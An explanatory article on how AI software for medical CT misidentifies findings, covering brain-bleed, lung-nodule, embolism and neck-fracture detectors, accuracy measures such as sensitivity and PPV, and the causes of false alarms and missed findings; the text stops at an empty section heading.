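# Misidentification by AI in Medical CT: How Errors Arise, How They Are Detected, and When Clinicians Should Be Asked to Check

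## How AI reads a CT scan and how its errors are counted

Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Hospitals use it to look for conditions such as bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs, lung nodules and aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery). A radiologist, a doctor who specializes in medical images, reads the scan and writes a report. Many hospitals now also run artificial intelligence (AI) software that searches the same scans for particular findings. The software sometimes makes misidentifications, either flagging a harmless structure as disease or missing disease that is there. How much harm these errors do depends on how often they happen, in which patients, and whether anyone catches them.

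### From X-rays to a stack of slices

In a CT scanner, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much of the beam gets through. From measurements at many angles, a computer works out how strongly each small block of tissue weakens the X-rays. These blocks, called voxels, are the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. The computer arranges them in slices, each a cross-section of the body. A slice is typically 512 by 512 pixels. The head scans in *Smooth Attention for Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2023), a study of brain-bleed detection, had between 24 and 57 slices each.

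Every voxel holds a number in Hounsfield units (HU). The scale sets water at 0 and air at −1000, and places every other material by its attenuation coefficient μ, which expresses how strongly the material weakens X-rays:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

Dense bone can exceed 1,000 Hounsfield units on a CT scan. Brain tissue measures roughly 20 to 40 and freshly clotted blood roughly 50 to 80, so finding a brain bleed depends on detecting a difference of a few dozen units on a scale that spans thousands.

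The numbers also depend on how the hospital takes the scan. Slice thickness is the depth of tissue averaged into one slice, from under a millimeter to about 5 mm. A contrast agent is an iodine-based liquid that staff inject into a vein to make blood vessels appear bright. Radiologists need it to see a clot in a lung artery, but they usually look for a brain bleed without it because fresh blood also appears bright. The reconstruction kernel is the filter that turns raw measurements into an image. A soft kernel gives a smooth image that suits brain tissue, while a sharp one shows the edges of bone more clearly but adds noise. One visit to the scanner often produces several series, which are stacks of images of the same head made with different settings, and the software's accuracy depends on which series it analyzes.

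### One head CT through a detection model

*Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* (Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives an unusually full account of such a model, built largely at the Indian company Qure.ai. The model is old by the field's standards, but newer ones still follow most of its steps.

The software first has to find the right series, which here meant the one without contrast, in crosswise slices through the head, with a soft kernel. Scanners save images in a format called DICOM, often with one slice per file, so a program has to sort the files by their position labels and stack them, as *Unsupervised Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage Segmentation with Mixture Models* (2021) describes. Some scans fail at this stage. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a test of a commercial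 program called CINA, excluded 10 of 824 scans for reasons including uneven slice thickness, a contrast series in the file, and blur from patient movement. Published accuracy figures therefore often describe only the scans the software could use.

In the next step, preprocessing, Chilamkurthy and colleagues resampled every scan to slices about 5 mm thick and shrank each slice to 224 by 224 pixels. For a scan with 0.625 mm slices, this combines about 40 original voxels into one. They then applied windows, which are ranges of Hounsfield units (HU) that the software stretches from black to white, discarding differences outside the range. The usual brain window has a level of 40 and a width of 80, so everything below 0 HU turns black, everything above 80 HU turns white, and the contrast between brain and blood becomes visible. The team added a bone window, because a fracture can be a sign of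 bleeding beneath it, and a third window that helps separate the skull from blood lying against it. *CT Scans As Video* (2026) used the same brain window eight years later.

A neural network, a model whose many adjustable weights are tuned on labeled examples, then scores each slice. It gives five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each type of bleed: inside the brain tissue, inside the brain's fluid-filled chambers, and in three different layers between brain and skull. The team trained it on 165,809 hand-labeled slices from 4,304 scans. Labeling that many slices takes a lot of expert time. *Smooth Attention for Deep Multiple Instance Learning* describes a model that avoids this by learning from scan labels alone, which record only whether there is a bleed somewhere in the scan. It used slice labels only to check the results.

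The software must combine the slice scores into one score for the whole scan. The method matters because a single high score among forty slices could come from a small bleed or from noise. Chilamkurthy and colleagues used a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees. *CT Scans As Video* treats the slices as video frames and tracks a suspected bleed from one frame to the next, to recover bleeding that a slice-by-slice detector would miss.

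The software flags a scan only if its score, say 0.6, is above a threshold that someone has chosen. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but also causes more false alarms. Chilamkurthy and colleagues reported two settings for each finding, one that flagged about 90% of the scans with the finding and another that left about 90% of the scans without it unflagged. The better setting depends on whether the hospital is more concerned about missed bleeds or needless interruptions.

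The radiologist sees an alert, a heat map or both. To produce the heat map, Chilamkurthy and colleagues trained a second network on 1,706 images in which annotators had marked the bleeding pixel by pixel. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the alert at a busy trauma hospital in Melbourne that was trying out a commercial program, Aidoc. The hospital's system removed the patient's identity from each head CT and sent the scan to the vendor's cloud. If the software flagged the scan, a notice appeared in a small window on several of the radiologists' workstations.

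### Kinds of error and kinds of product

The software's output can be wrong in several ways. A false positive is a reported finding that isn't there, and a false negative is a missed finding. The software may also detect a real bleed but assign it the wrong type or mark the wrong place. It may also get a measurement wrong, which can lead to one of the other errors. For example, Chilamkurthy and colleagues counted midline shift (when pressure pushes the brain's center line to one side) only above 5 mm, so a program that measured a true shift of 6 mm as 4 mm would miss the finding.

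Accuracy studies usually score each scan as a whole, which hides some of these errors. Suppose the software marks a harmless calcification on the left side of a head as a bleed and misses a small bleed on the right. This counts as a correct result because the software flagged a scan that contains a bleed.

The errors a product can make depend on its output. Triage software moves suspicious scans up the reading list and alerts staff. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a separate category, which the FDA's *Product Classification* defines as software that gives no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". Such software does not report the type of bleed, so it cannot misidentify the type. A detection aid marks places on the image for the reader to examine. A diagnosis aid also characterizes what is there. The US rule on *Radiological computer-assisted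 diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), covers software that describes how suspicious a lesion looks on CT and other images but leaves the diagnosis to the clinician.

Some products do several jobs. According to the company's announcement, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), its chest CT software qCT Lung detects lung nodules of 4 to 30 mm, describes their texture and outline, and measures their diameter and volume. In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorizations and found that the most frequent use of AI was quantitative image analysis, which includes measurements like these.

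The FDA's list of authorized AI devices held 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,230 belong to radiology, which includes X-ray, MRI, ultrasound and mammography as well as CT. The number shows little beyond what companies may sell in the United States. All but 61 of the devices were authorized through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for evidence on the devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, and found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

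### The measures of accuracy

Researchers count an AI's errors against a reference standard, the judgment treated as the truth in a study, which is usually the opinion of one or more experts. Chilamkurthy and colleagues used two standards. For 21,095 scans, they used the findings that a text-processing program extracted from the original radiology reports. For another 491, three senior radiologists read each scan independently and the majority decided. The first method takes less work but carries over whatever the original radiologist missed. The second is better, but experts can disagree. For example, in the test of CINA, two neuroradiologists at first differed on 21 of 814 scans. A reported AI error is therefore a disagreement with the reference standard, and in a small share of cases the standard itself will be wrong.

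Once each scan has a true label and an AI result, four counts follow. CINA flagged 233 scans that had a bleed and 14 that did not. It left 545 bleed-free scans unflagged and missed 22 bleeds. All the usual measures come from these numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased scans that the software flags: 233 of 255, or 91.4%.
- Specificity is the share of disease-free scans that it does not flag: 545 of 559, or 97.5%.
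- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged scans that have the disease: 233 of 247, or 94.3%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged scans that do not have it: 545 of 567, or 96.1%.

Sensitivity and specificity each look at one group of patients, the sick or the well. A radiologist with an alert on the screen does not know which group the patient belongs to, and wants to know how likely the alert is to be right. That is the PPV, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of scans in a given setting that show the disease:

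PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the CINA test, 31% of the scans showed a bleed, far more than most hospitals would see in routine head CTs. At a prevalence of 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a PPV of about 80% instead of 94%. Test sets often have a high proportion of scans with disease because a study needs enough bleeds to measure sensitivity. But their PPV does not apply to a hospital with a different mix of patients.

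### Why the same software can look good in one department and bad in another

Suppose a program detects brain bleeds with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. These values are realistic, since *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.9% and 95.1% from pooled studies of commercial software. One hospital runs the program in an emergency department, where 10% of head CTs show a bleed, and in an outpatient clinic, where 1% do.

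| | Emergency, 10% prevalence | Outpatient, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 100 |
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| Missed bleeds | 10 | 10 |
| Scans without a bleed | 900 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 45 | 495 |
| PPV | 90 of 135 (67%) | 90 of 585 (15%) |
| NPV | 855 of 865 (98.8%) | 9,405 of 9,415 (99.9%) |

The software is identical in both columns and catches the same share of bleeds, but two in three of its alerts are right in the emergency department and fewer than one in six are right in the clinic. Radiologists in the two places would form opposite opinions of the product, each accurately reflecting their own experience.

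The high NPV in the last row is weak evidence that the software catches bleeds. In the outpatient clinic, 99% of scans have no bleed, so a program that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 99%. When disease is rare, NPV is almost always high, even if the software misses many of the actual bleeds.

Small differences in specificity can change the PPV substantially. Alhasan and colleagues give a confidence interval for specificity of 92.8% to 97.4%. With 10% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, the PPV would be 58% at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end. Individual studies show the same effect. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, sensitivity and specificity were both at least 90% and about 12% of the scans showed a bleed, but only 56.7% of the flags were correct. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*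 reports on a different program, with a lower sensitivity of 85.3% and a slightly lower prevalence of 9.2%. Its PPV was higher, at 81.3%, because its specificity was 98.3%.

Prevalence can vary widely even within one emergency department. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 38.4% of patients with major trauma had a bleed, compared with 9.6% of patients with minor trauma. The program from the table would have a PPV of 92% in the first group and 66% in the second.

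The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, but they may not. At the Melbourne hospital, Zia and colleagues compared the software's flags with a neuroradiologist's second reading of 1,446 head CTs. Among inpatients, 30.3% of scans showed a bleed and the PPV was 93.4%. In the emergency department, the prevalence was 6.3% and the PPV was 64.8%, a drop the formula predicts. Outpatients had a higher prevalence than emergency patients, 13.4%, but a lower PPV, 53.8%. If the software had worked as well on outpatients as on emergency patients, the outpatient PPV should have been about 81%.

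Prevalence cannot explain that gap, because the software itself performed worse on the outpatient scans. Its sensitivity was 53.8%, compared with 82.1% in the emergency department, and its specificity was 92.9%, compared with 97.0%. Only 13 outpatients had a bleed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Zia and colleagues suspect that the outpatient bleeds were different. Four of the six that the software missed were subacute, meaning some days old, and blood becomes less bright on CT as it ages.

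## What the software mistakes for disease, and what it misses

On a head CT without contrast, a program that looks for fresh bleeding has to find a patch slightly denser than brain, in a place where blood can collect. It can mistake harmless structures that fit this description for blood, and it can miss real bleeds that are small, have faded with age, or lie right next to something equally bright. Lungs and bones pose similar problems at other densities.

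### The Geneva study

*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared Aidoc, the program from the Melbourne trial, with the residents (doctors training in radiology) on duty at Geneva University Hospitals. For three months, emergency head CTs for a suspected bleed went both to the software and to a resident, who wrote a first report. A fully qualified (attending) radiologist then checked and signed the report. Neither doctor saw the AI's results, which the hospital stored in a separate archive. Of the 2,153 scans, 331 (15.4%) showed a bleed.

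The software had a sensitivity of 84.0% and a specificity of 94.4%, compared with 96.4% and 99.6% for the residents. The software missed 53 bleeds and raised 101 false alarms, while the residents missed 12 and raised about eight.

The comparison probably favors the residents a little. The reference standard was the attending's final report, and the attending had the resident's report to start from, so a bleed that both overlooked would count as no bleed. An experienced radiologist reviewed the images that the AI had marked and found no bleed that the attendings had missed, but nobody followed up the patients on whom the AI and the attending disagreed. Still, this bias is unlikely to explain a difference of 41 missed bleeds.

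The software found 6 of the 12 bleeds that the residents missed. Three of these were small subarachnoid bleeds, which lie in the fluid-filled space over the brain's surface. Together, the residents and the software found 325 of the 331 bleeds. To catch all six of the additional bleeds, a hospital would need someone to accept the six correct alerts and dismiss 101 wrong ones.

### Harmless structures that look like blood

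False alarms from three hospitals show what the software confuses with bleeding. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Qure.ai's program qER on 682 head CTs of trauma patients in Poitiers. The counts from Geneva and from Zia and colleagues in Melbourne are for Aidoc's software.

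| Cause of false alarm | Geneva | Poitiers | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds or thickening of the brain's lining | 35 | not listed | 16 |
| Tumors and other dense masses | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Artifacts | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Calcifications | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Blood vessels | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Other | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 101 | 46 | 40 |

The categories overlap. A calcified fold of the lining could fit in either of two rows, and the Poitiers figure for vessels includes other normal structures.

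The brain's outer lining, the dura, folds inward to form two sheets. The falx stands upright between the two halves of the brain, and the tentorium forms a roof over the cerebellum. Both are slightly denser than brain, and both can thicken or calcify. A subdural bleed, which lies between the dura and the brain, can spread along these sheets and appear as a thin bright line in the same place. The software can therefore mistake a fold for a bleed, or miss a bleed that lies along a fold. In Geneva, thickened dura accounted for 35 false alarms, and 19 of the 53 missed bleeds were fresh subdural ones 2 to 5 mm thick, mostly along the falx or tentorium. A lower threshold might catch more of those bleeds but would probably flag more healthy folds too.

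Calcium should be easier to tell from blood, because it is often far denser. But the brain window gives everything above 80 HU the same brightness, so a program that works from windowed images loses the difference. Averaging within a voxel can also hide the difference. If calcium at 150 HU fills a third of a voxel and brain at 35 HU fills the rest, the voxel measures about 73 HU, which is within the range of fresh blood. One Geneva patient had calcium deposits deep in both halves of the brain, and the software marked those on the right as a bleed. The matching deposits on the left would strongly suggest to a radiologist that both are harmless.

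Some tumors are also dense, including meningiomas, which grow from the brain's lining, have tightly packed cells, and often contain calcium. Artifacts are bright or dark patches on the scan that don't correspond to anything in the patient. A common kind, beam hardening, occurs when thick bone absorbs the weaker X-rays first. The computer then miscalculates the density of the tissue behind the bone and produces false streaks, mostly near the base of the skull.

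The software can also mistake changes left by surgery or a stroke for bleeding. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) reports 157 false alarms from Aidoc at a university hospital in Basel. Such changes accounted for 37 of them, the largest identifiable group. Radiologists could easily recognize most of these because they lay in the surgical field or the damaged area.

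Stroke patients are an especially hard group. Endler, Ouaret and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*, tested Aidoc in Salzburg on 495 scans taken within 48 hours after doctors treated a blocked brain artery from inside the vessel. The software raised false alarms on 46 of the 298 scans without a bleed, a specificity of only 84.6%. Brain tissue that dies in a stroke takes up water and darkens on CT, so a normal artery or a surviving patch of brain beside it looks bright by comparison. Vessels caused 19 of the false alarms and surviving tissue caused 12. The radiologists made the same mistake less often, reporting 11 bleeds that were not there, seven of which were surviving tissue.

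Products also differ in what they confuse with blood. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran Aidoc and two other programs on the same 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital. The other two vendors asked for anonymity, so the paper calls their programs AI-A and AI-B. Of the 110 harmless structures that AI-A marked, 85 were the falx or a neighboring vein channel. AI-B marked those structures only 7 times, but it marked ordinary brain tissue 23 times, and in 17 other places the reviewers found nothing to explain the alert. Aidoc's most common error was mistaking a meningioma for blood, which accounted for 14 of its 39 errors.

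Sensitivity varied widely among the three programs, from 61.4% for AI-A and 63.6% for AI-B to 90.3% for Aidoc. Different thresholds cannot explain this gap, because Aidoc also had the highest specificity (99.0%, against 97.2% and 97.5%). Regulatory status would not have helped a hospital choose between them, since all three had clearance in both Europe and the United States.

### Bleeds that the software misses

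Small bleeds are hard to find because they take up little of the image, and averaging across the thickness of a slice reduces their contrast. Suppose a layer of blood 2 mm thick, at 65 HU, lies flat within a 5 mm slice, and brain at 35 HU fills the rest. That spot then measures 47 HU, so the blood is 12 HU brighter than the surrounding brain instead of 30. In Geneva, the software missed seven bleeds in the brain tissue, all between 2 and 5 mm across.

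Studies score whole scans, so the software has more than one chance to flag a patient with several bleeds. In Geneva, its sensitivity was 95.2% when there was blood in several places and 69.2% when there was blood in only one. The residents' sensitivity differed much less, at 98.4% and 93.7%.

Over days and weeks, a clot's density falls to that of brain and then below it. In Geneva, the software found only 2 of the 8 chronic subdural bleeds and 2 of the 4 subacute ones, while the residents found all 12. In Basel, the software found 9 of 27 chronic ones. Radiologists can recognize an old subdural bleed by its shape and by the way it pushes the brain's surface inward, even when its density does not distinguish it from brain.

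Position matters most for subarachnoid blood, which collects in narrow grooves, mixes there with fluid much darker than brain, and often lies close to the bright skull. Sensitivity for these bleeds was 78.6% in Geneva. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in three Russian programs at 67 Moscow hospitals. The programs missed 45 of 1,101 bleeds, and about three quarters of the misses were subarachnoid. They also raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists, who could consult the AI's results, raised four.

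The software found all 12 bleeds that the Moscow radiologists missed, but 12 cases are too few to rely on. Khoruzhaya and colleagues calculate that the software could miss as many as 26.5% of the bleeds that radiologists miss. In Geneva, the software missed six of the bleeds that the residents missed.

Some weaknesses are specific to one product. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that Viz.ai's program had a sensitivity of 94% for bleeds in the brain tissue but only 44% for bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled chambers. Aidoc found 34 of 35 of these chamber bleeds in Basel. A department that knows only a product's overall sensitivity would not know about such a gap.

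### Why one product scores 68% in one hospital and 92% in another

*FDA-approved deep learning software application versus radiologists with different levels of expertise* (2022) reported a sensitivity of 68.2% for Aidoc at an Austrian hospital. In *Diagnostic accuracy and failure mode analysis of a deep learning algorithm*, Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021) found a sensitivity of 92.3% for the same product at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Sensitivities at other hospitals fall in between.

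| Hospital | Scans | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2,188 | 9.8% | 68.2% | 96.8% |
| Melbourne (emergency) | 884 | 6.3% | 82.1% | 97.0% |
| Geneva | 2,153 | 15.4% | 84.0% | 94.4% |
| Basel | 3,017 | 14.3% | 87.2% | 93.9% |
| Stockholm | 3,902 | 4.5% | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| Wisconsin | 3,605 | 9.7% | 92.3% | 97.7% |

Chance explains part of the spread, since the Melbourne figure is based on 56 bleeds and has a confidence interval of 69.6% to 91.1%. But the Austrian hospital had 214 bleeds and Wisconsin had 349, too many for chance to explain the 24-point gap between them. Prevalence doesn't explain it either, because the two hospitals had almost the same share of scans with a bleed.

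A more likely cause is the mix of bleeds, because overall sensitivity is an average over easy and hard cases. In Geneva, the software found 97.7% of cases with several types of bleed at once, which made up 39% of the total, and 58.5% of those with a subdural bleed alone, which made up 20%. If those two shares were swapped, overall sensitivity would drop from 84% to about 76%, even though the software would be as good at detecting each type as before. The Wisconsin data support this explanation. Ridley reports in *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* that accuracy there depended on the type and number of bleeds, the patient's age and previous brain surgery. The researchers found no differences in image quality between the scans the software got right and those it got wrong.

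The studies also differ in how they determined which scans showed a bleed. In Wisconsin, the researchers assumed that the software and the original neuroradiologist were right whenever they agreed. Bleeds that both missed were therefore not counted, which raises the measured sensitivity. The Stockholm study had the same problem, because nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that two radiologists and all three programs had classified as negative. In the Austrian study, a resident and a radiologist reread the scans, and a neuroradiologist settled their disagreements. That method is more likely to find small bleeds, which routine reading can overlook and the software tends to miss.

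Specificity also depends on which patients a study excludes. Järlevi and colleagues used only each patient's first scan and set out to remove patients with tumors. Their hospital also has no neurosurgery department, so it probably sees fewer patients with surgical changes to the head. These factors should raise specificity, but it is hard to say by how much, because meningiomas still appear in their list of false alarms even though, according to a note, the final group contained none.

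Finally, studies of the same product may test different versions of its software. The Geneva study tested version 1.0 of Aidoc and the Melbourne study tested version 1.3, and an update can change the results considerably. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, ran two versions of a Siemens program on the same 996 scans in Würzburg. The newer version raised sensitivity from 77.7% to 88.3%, finding 11 more bleeds, but doubled false alarms from 22 to 44.

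These studies can't show how much each cause contributes, because no two of them used both the same scans and the same method. Pooled averages hide such differences. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a sensitivity of 94.5%, higher than at any hospital in the table. It includes research algorithms and tests on public datasets, so its average is a poor guide to how a particular product will perform in a particular emergency department.

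### Lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small, roughly round spot. Most are harmless, but some are early cancers. A solid nodule is easy to see against the air in the lung, but blood vessels have nearly the same density and can be mistaken for one. A vessel that runs straight through a slice looks like a round spot, and only the neighboring slices show that it is a tube. A band of scar tissue can also look round in cross-section and be mistaken for a nodule. Nodules that touch a vessel or the chest wall are easy to miss because no rim of air separates them from their surroundings.

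Nodule software can also find a real nodule and describe it wrongly. Radiologists classify nodules as solid, ground-glass (hazy) or part-solid (a mix of the two). Type and size together determine how soon a patient needs another scan. A hazy nodule has no sharp edge, so its measured diameter depends on where the software draws the border, which can shift with the reconstruction kernel and radiation dose. The software can also assign a nodule to the wrong lobe, because the boundaries between lobes are thin and often incomplete on CT.

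Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared the output of one FDA-cleared tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CTs at Massachusetts General Hospital. A senior radiologist reviewed the disagreements. The tool and the report agreed completely in only 104 cases (16.0%). In 340 cases (52.3%), they differed on a nodule that the researchers considered important enough to affect the patient's care:

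- In 180 of these, the tool missed a nodule or reported a false one.
- In 70, the size was wrong.
- In 50, the lobe was wrong.
- In 40, the density type was wrong.

These figures overstate the problem. Full agreement required a match on the presence, number, size and location of nodules, and two radiologists would often fail that test. The reference standard favored the original reports, and the reviewer sided with them in all but two cases. The line between important and unimportant nodules is also unclear. It is set at roughly 6 mm, yet the paper's examples of missed important nodules include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm. Because the study counted disagreements per scan, its data cannot yield a sensitivity or specificity. The study does provide good reason to check the tool's measurements before copying them into a report. In one example, the tool measured a ground-glass nodule at 8 mm where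 the radiologist had measured 5 mm, a fourfold difference in volume.

### Clots in the lung arteries

In scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in a lung artery, the contrast is reversed, and the clot appears dark inside a bright artery. Anything that darkens part of an artery can look like a clot. If the scan starts too early or too late, the contrast agent fills the arteries unevenly, and patches of unmixed blood look like clots. Breathing during the scan blurs small arteries into the surrounding lung. Very concentrated contrast agent in the large vein above the heart produces dark streaks across the arteries beside it. A lymph node next to an artery or a small airway full of mucus can also be mistaken for a clot.

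The same physics also causes the software to miss clots. In an artery only 2 or 3 mm wide, averaging mixes the dark clot with the bright blood around it and the air outside the artery. An old clot may cling to the artery wall as a thin layer, so the vessel looks narrow instead of blocked.

### Fractures of the neck

On CT, a fresh fracture appears as a thin dark line through bright bone, sometimes with a step where the pieces have shifted. Older spines have many similar features, such as bone spurs, worn joints and small loose fragments. An old fracture can look much like a new one, and the channels that carry blood vessels through bone also appear as dark lines.

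Early results with such software were poor. In 2021, Voter's team tested Aidoc's neck fracture program on 1,904 scans in Wisconsin. Ridley's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?* reports that the program missed 55 of 122 fractures, a sensitivity of 54.9%. It also raised 106 false alarms, most often because of worn bone. The fractures it missed were often old or in bone spurs.

Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, report much better figures for a newer product, CINA-CSpine, with a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 91.9% in 328 patients from the United States and France. Some of the improvement may be due to the newer study counting old fractures as negative, since the program does not look for them. The Wisconsin study counted a missed old fracture as an error. The newer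 study also excluded patients with metal implants in the neck, and some of its authors work for the manufacturer.

Six of the program's 14 false alarms came from worn or thinning bone, three from old fractures and three from artifacts. All 15 missed fractures were small, and in nine of them the pieces had not shifted. Some of the 29 scans that the program got wrong were also hard for experts, as the first two radiologists had disagreed on 10 of them.

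Nearly half of the patients in this study had a fracture, so the PPV of 90.9% is misleading for everyday use. At the Wisconsin prevalence of 6.4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 43%, not far above the older program's 38.7% there.

Software for the whole spine is less advanced. Stojanovski, Hönning and colleagues tested a prototype on 663 badly injured patients in Berlin in *Towards Automated Spine Fracture Detection on Whole-Body CT of Polytraumatized Patients* (2026). It raised at least three false alarms in 97.1% of the scans, often by marking the normal mesh of fine struts inside the vertebrae. The developers had chosen to accept up to five false alarms per scan so that it would miss fewer fractures. They also suspect that a change of scanner between training and testing contributed.

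### Which errors matter most to patients

An error does harm if it changes or prevents treatment before anyone notices. By that measure, many missed bleeds are minor. In Poitiers, a neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon used the NIRIS severity scale to grade the 11 bleeds that the software had missed. Ten were grade 1. The other was grade 2, in an 83-year-old who spent four days under observation and needed no procedure. Two of the 11 patients died in the hospital, one of a later stroke caused by a blocked artery and one of COVID-19. These results are reassuring, but the study included only 98 bleeds. Even with no dangerous misses among them, the true rate of dangerous misses could be as high as about 3% of bleeds.

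Missed subarachnoid blood is more worrying because it may come from a burst aneurysm, which can bleed again, often fatally. Early treatment can prevent that. Seyam and colleagues point out that the missed cases in Basel were in the grooves of the brain's surface, where bleeding rarely comes from an aneurysm. But in Geneva the software also missed blood in a fluid space at the base of the brain, close to the large arteries on which aneurysms form.

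A missed neck fracture can be serious even when it is small, because an unstable fracture may shift and injure the spinal cord. Five of the 15 fractures that CINA-CSpine missed were in the second vertebra from the top. Errors about lung nodules cause harm more slowly. A missed cancer can grow for months before the next scan, while a false nodule, or a real one measured as too large, can lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

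False alarms and misses can both endanger stroke patients. Most strokes come from a blocked artery, and doctors may treat them with a drug that dissolves clots. The drug works best early, but doctors must not give it to a patient with a bleed. In Geneva, 37 of the 101 false alarms were in patients suspected of having this kind of stroke. The software correctly flagged about 64 bleeds in the same group, so more than a third of its alerts there were wrong. After treatment, patients usually need drugs that prevent new clots. A false alarm can delay these drugs, and a missed bleed can lead doctors to give them to someone who is bleeding.

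Pedrini and colleagues expect radiologists to recognize most false alarms at a glance, and Seyam and colleagues say that the alerts did not disrupt their work. The danger is greater when a doctor acts on an alert before a radiologist has read the scan. The Geneva paper says a false alarm could lead to withheld clot-dissolving treatment, interrupted blood thinners and longer emergency stays. But the papers it cites for these harms are about head injury care and misreadings by human doctors, so they cannot show how often AI alerts have caused them.

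## How scanners, protocols and training data cause errors

A calcified fold of the dura resembles blood on any scanner, but other errors begin before the software analyzes any anatomy. The hospital's network may deliver the wrong images, the scanner's settings may change how a nodule looks, or the model may have been trained on scans unlike the ones it now receives.

### Scans that arrive wrong or not at all

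Hospital systems usually read the header, a set of text fields in each image file, to pick the right series for the software. *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* (2026) points out that these fields are often incomplete or ambiguous.

The body-part field is especially unreliable. Staff set up a scan by choosing a preset protocol, and *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* (2025) explains that they sometimes choose one meant for another body part because of the patient's anatomy. *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes a similar problem in MRI, where one field may list the brain and another the abdomen because a busy technologist left some preset values unchanged. If a head CT's header lists the neck, the bleed software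 may never receive the scan.

Another program can check the header by recognizing the body part from the image. One such program, tested in *Deep Learning Body Region Classification of MRI and CT Examinations* (2023), had a sensitivity of 92.5% on CT images. A newer labeling tool, tested in *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* (2026), named the body part correctly in 36 of 41 head CTs. Such tools make too many mistakes to replace the header, but a mismatch between the tool's label and the header is a good reason for someone to check the scan.

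*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the University of Pennsylvania that sends abdominal CTs to a program that checks for excess fat in the liver. Over 60 days, the hospitals' records listed 3,178 scans that might qualify. Of these, 2,697 reached the server, 991 met the technical requirements, and 784, about a quarter of those listed, produced a result that reached the radiologists.

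Much of this loss was deliberate. The system rejected 1,706 scans because their slices were uneven or outside a chosen range of thickness, partly to save processing time. The accidental losses are more worrying. The program finished analyzing another 207 scans, but network errors, which came in batches, blocked the results. A missing liver measurement does little harm, but if triage software fails this way, a radiologist who gets no alert may assume that the software found nothing.

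Technical failures lower a detector's sensitivity in practice. Alhasan and colleagues report technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2% for commercial bleed detectors. If a detector finds 90% of bleeds in the scans it processes but fails to process 5.2% of all scans, it finds only about 85% of bleeds overall. This assumes that bleeds are as common in the failed scans as in the rest. They may be more common, because badly injured patients often cannot lie still.

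Software can also accept a scan it should have rejected. CT perfusion programs estimate blood flow in the brain by tracking a contrast agent over about a minute. *Robust Quantification of Affected Brain Volume from Computed Tomography Perfusion* (2025) cites cases in which these programs missed flawed input and produced incorrect reports that a radiologist had to correct. An obvious failure is safer, but it still delays the result. *State of the AI* (2026) describes a model that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain. When the model failed, specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

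### How scanner settings change the image

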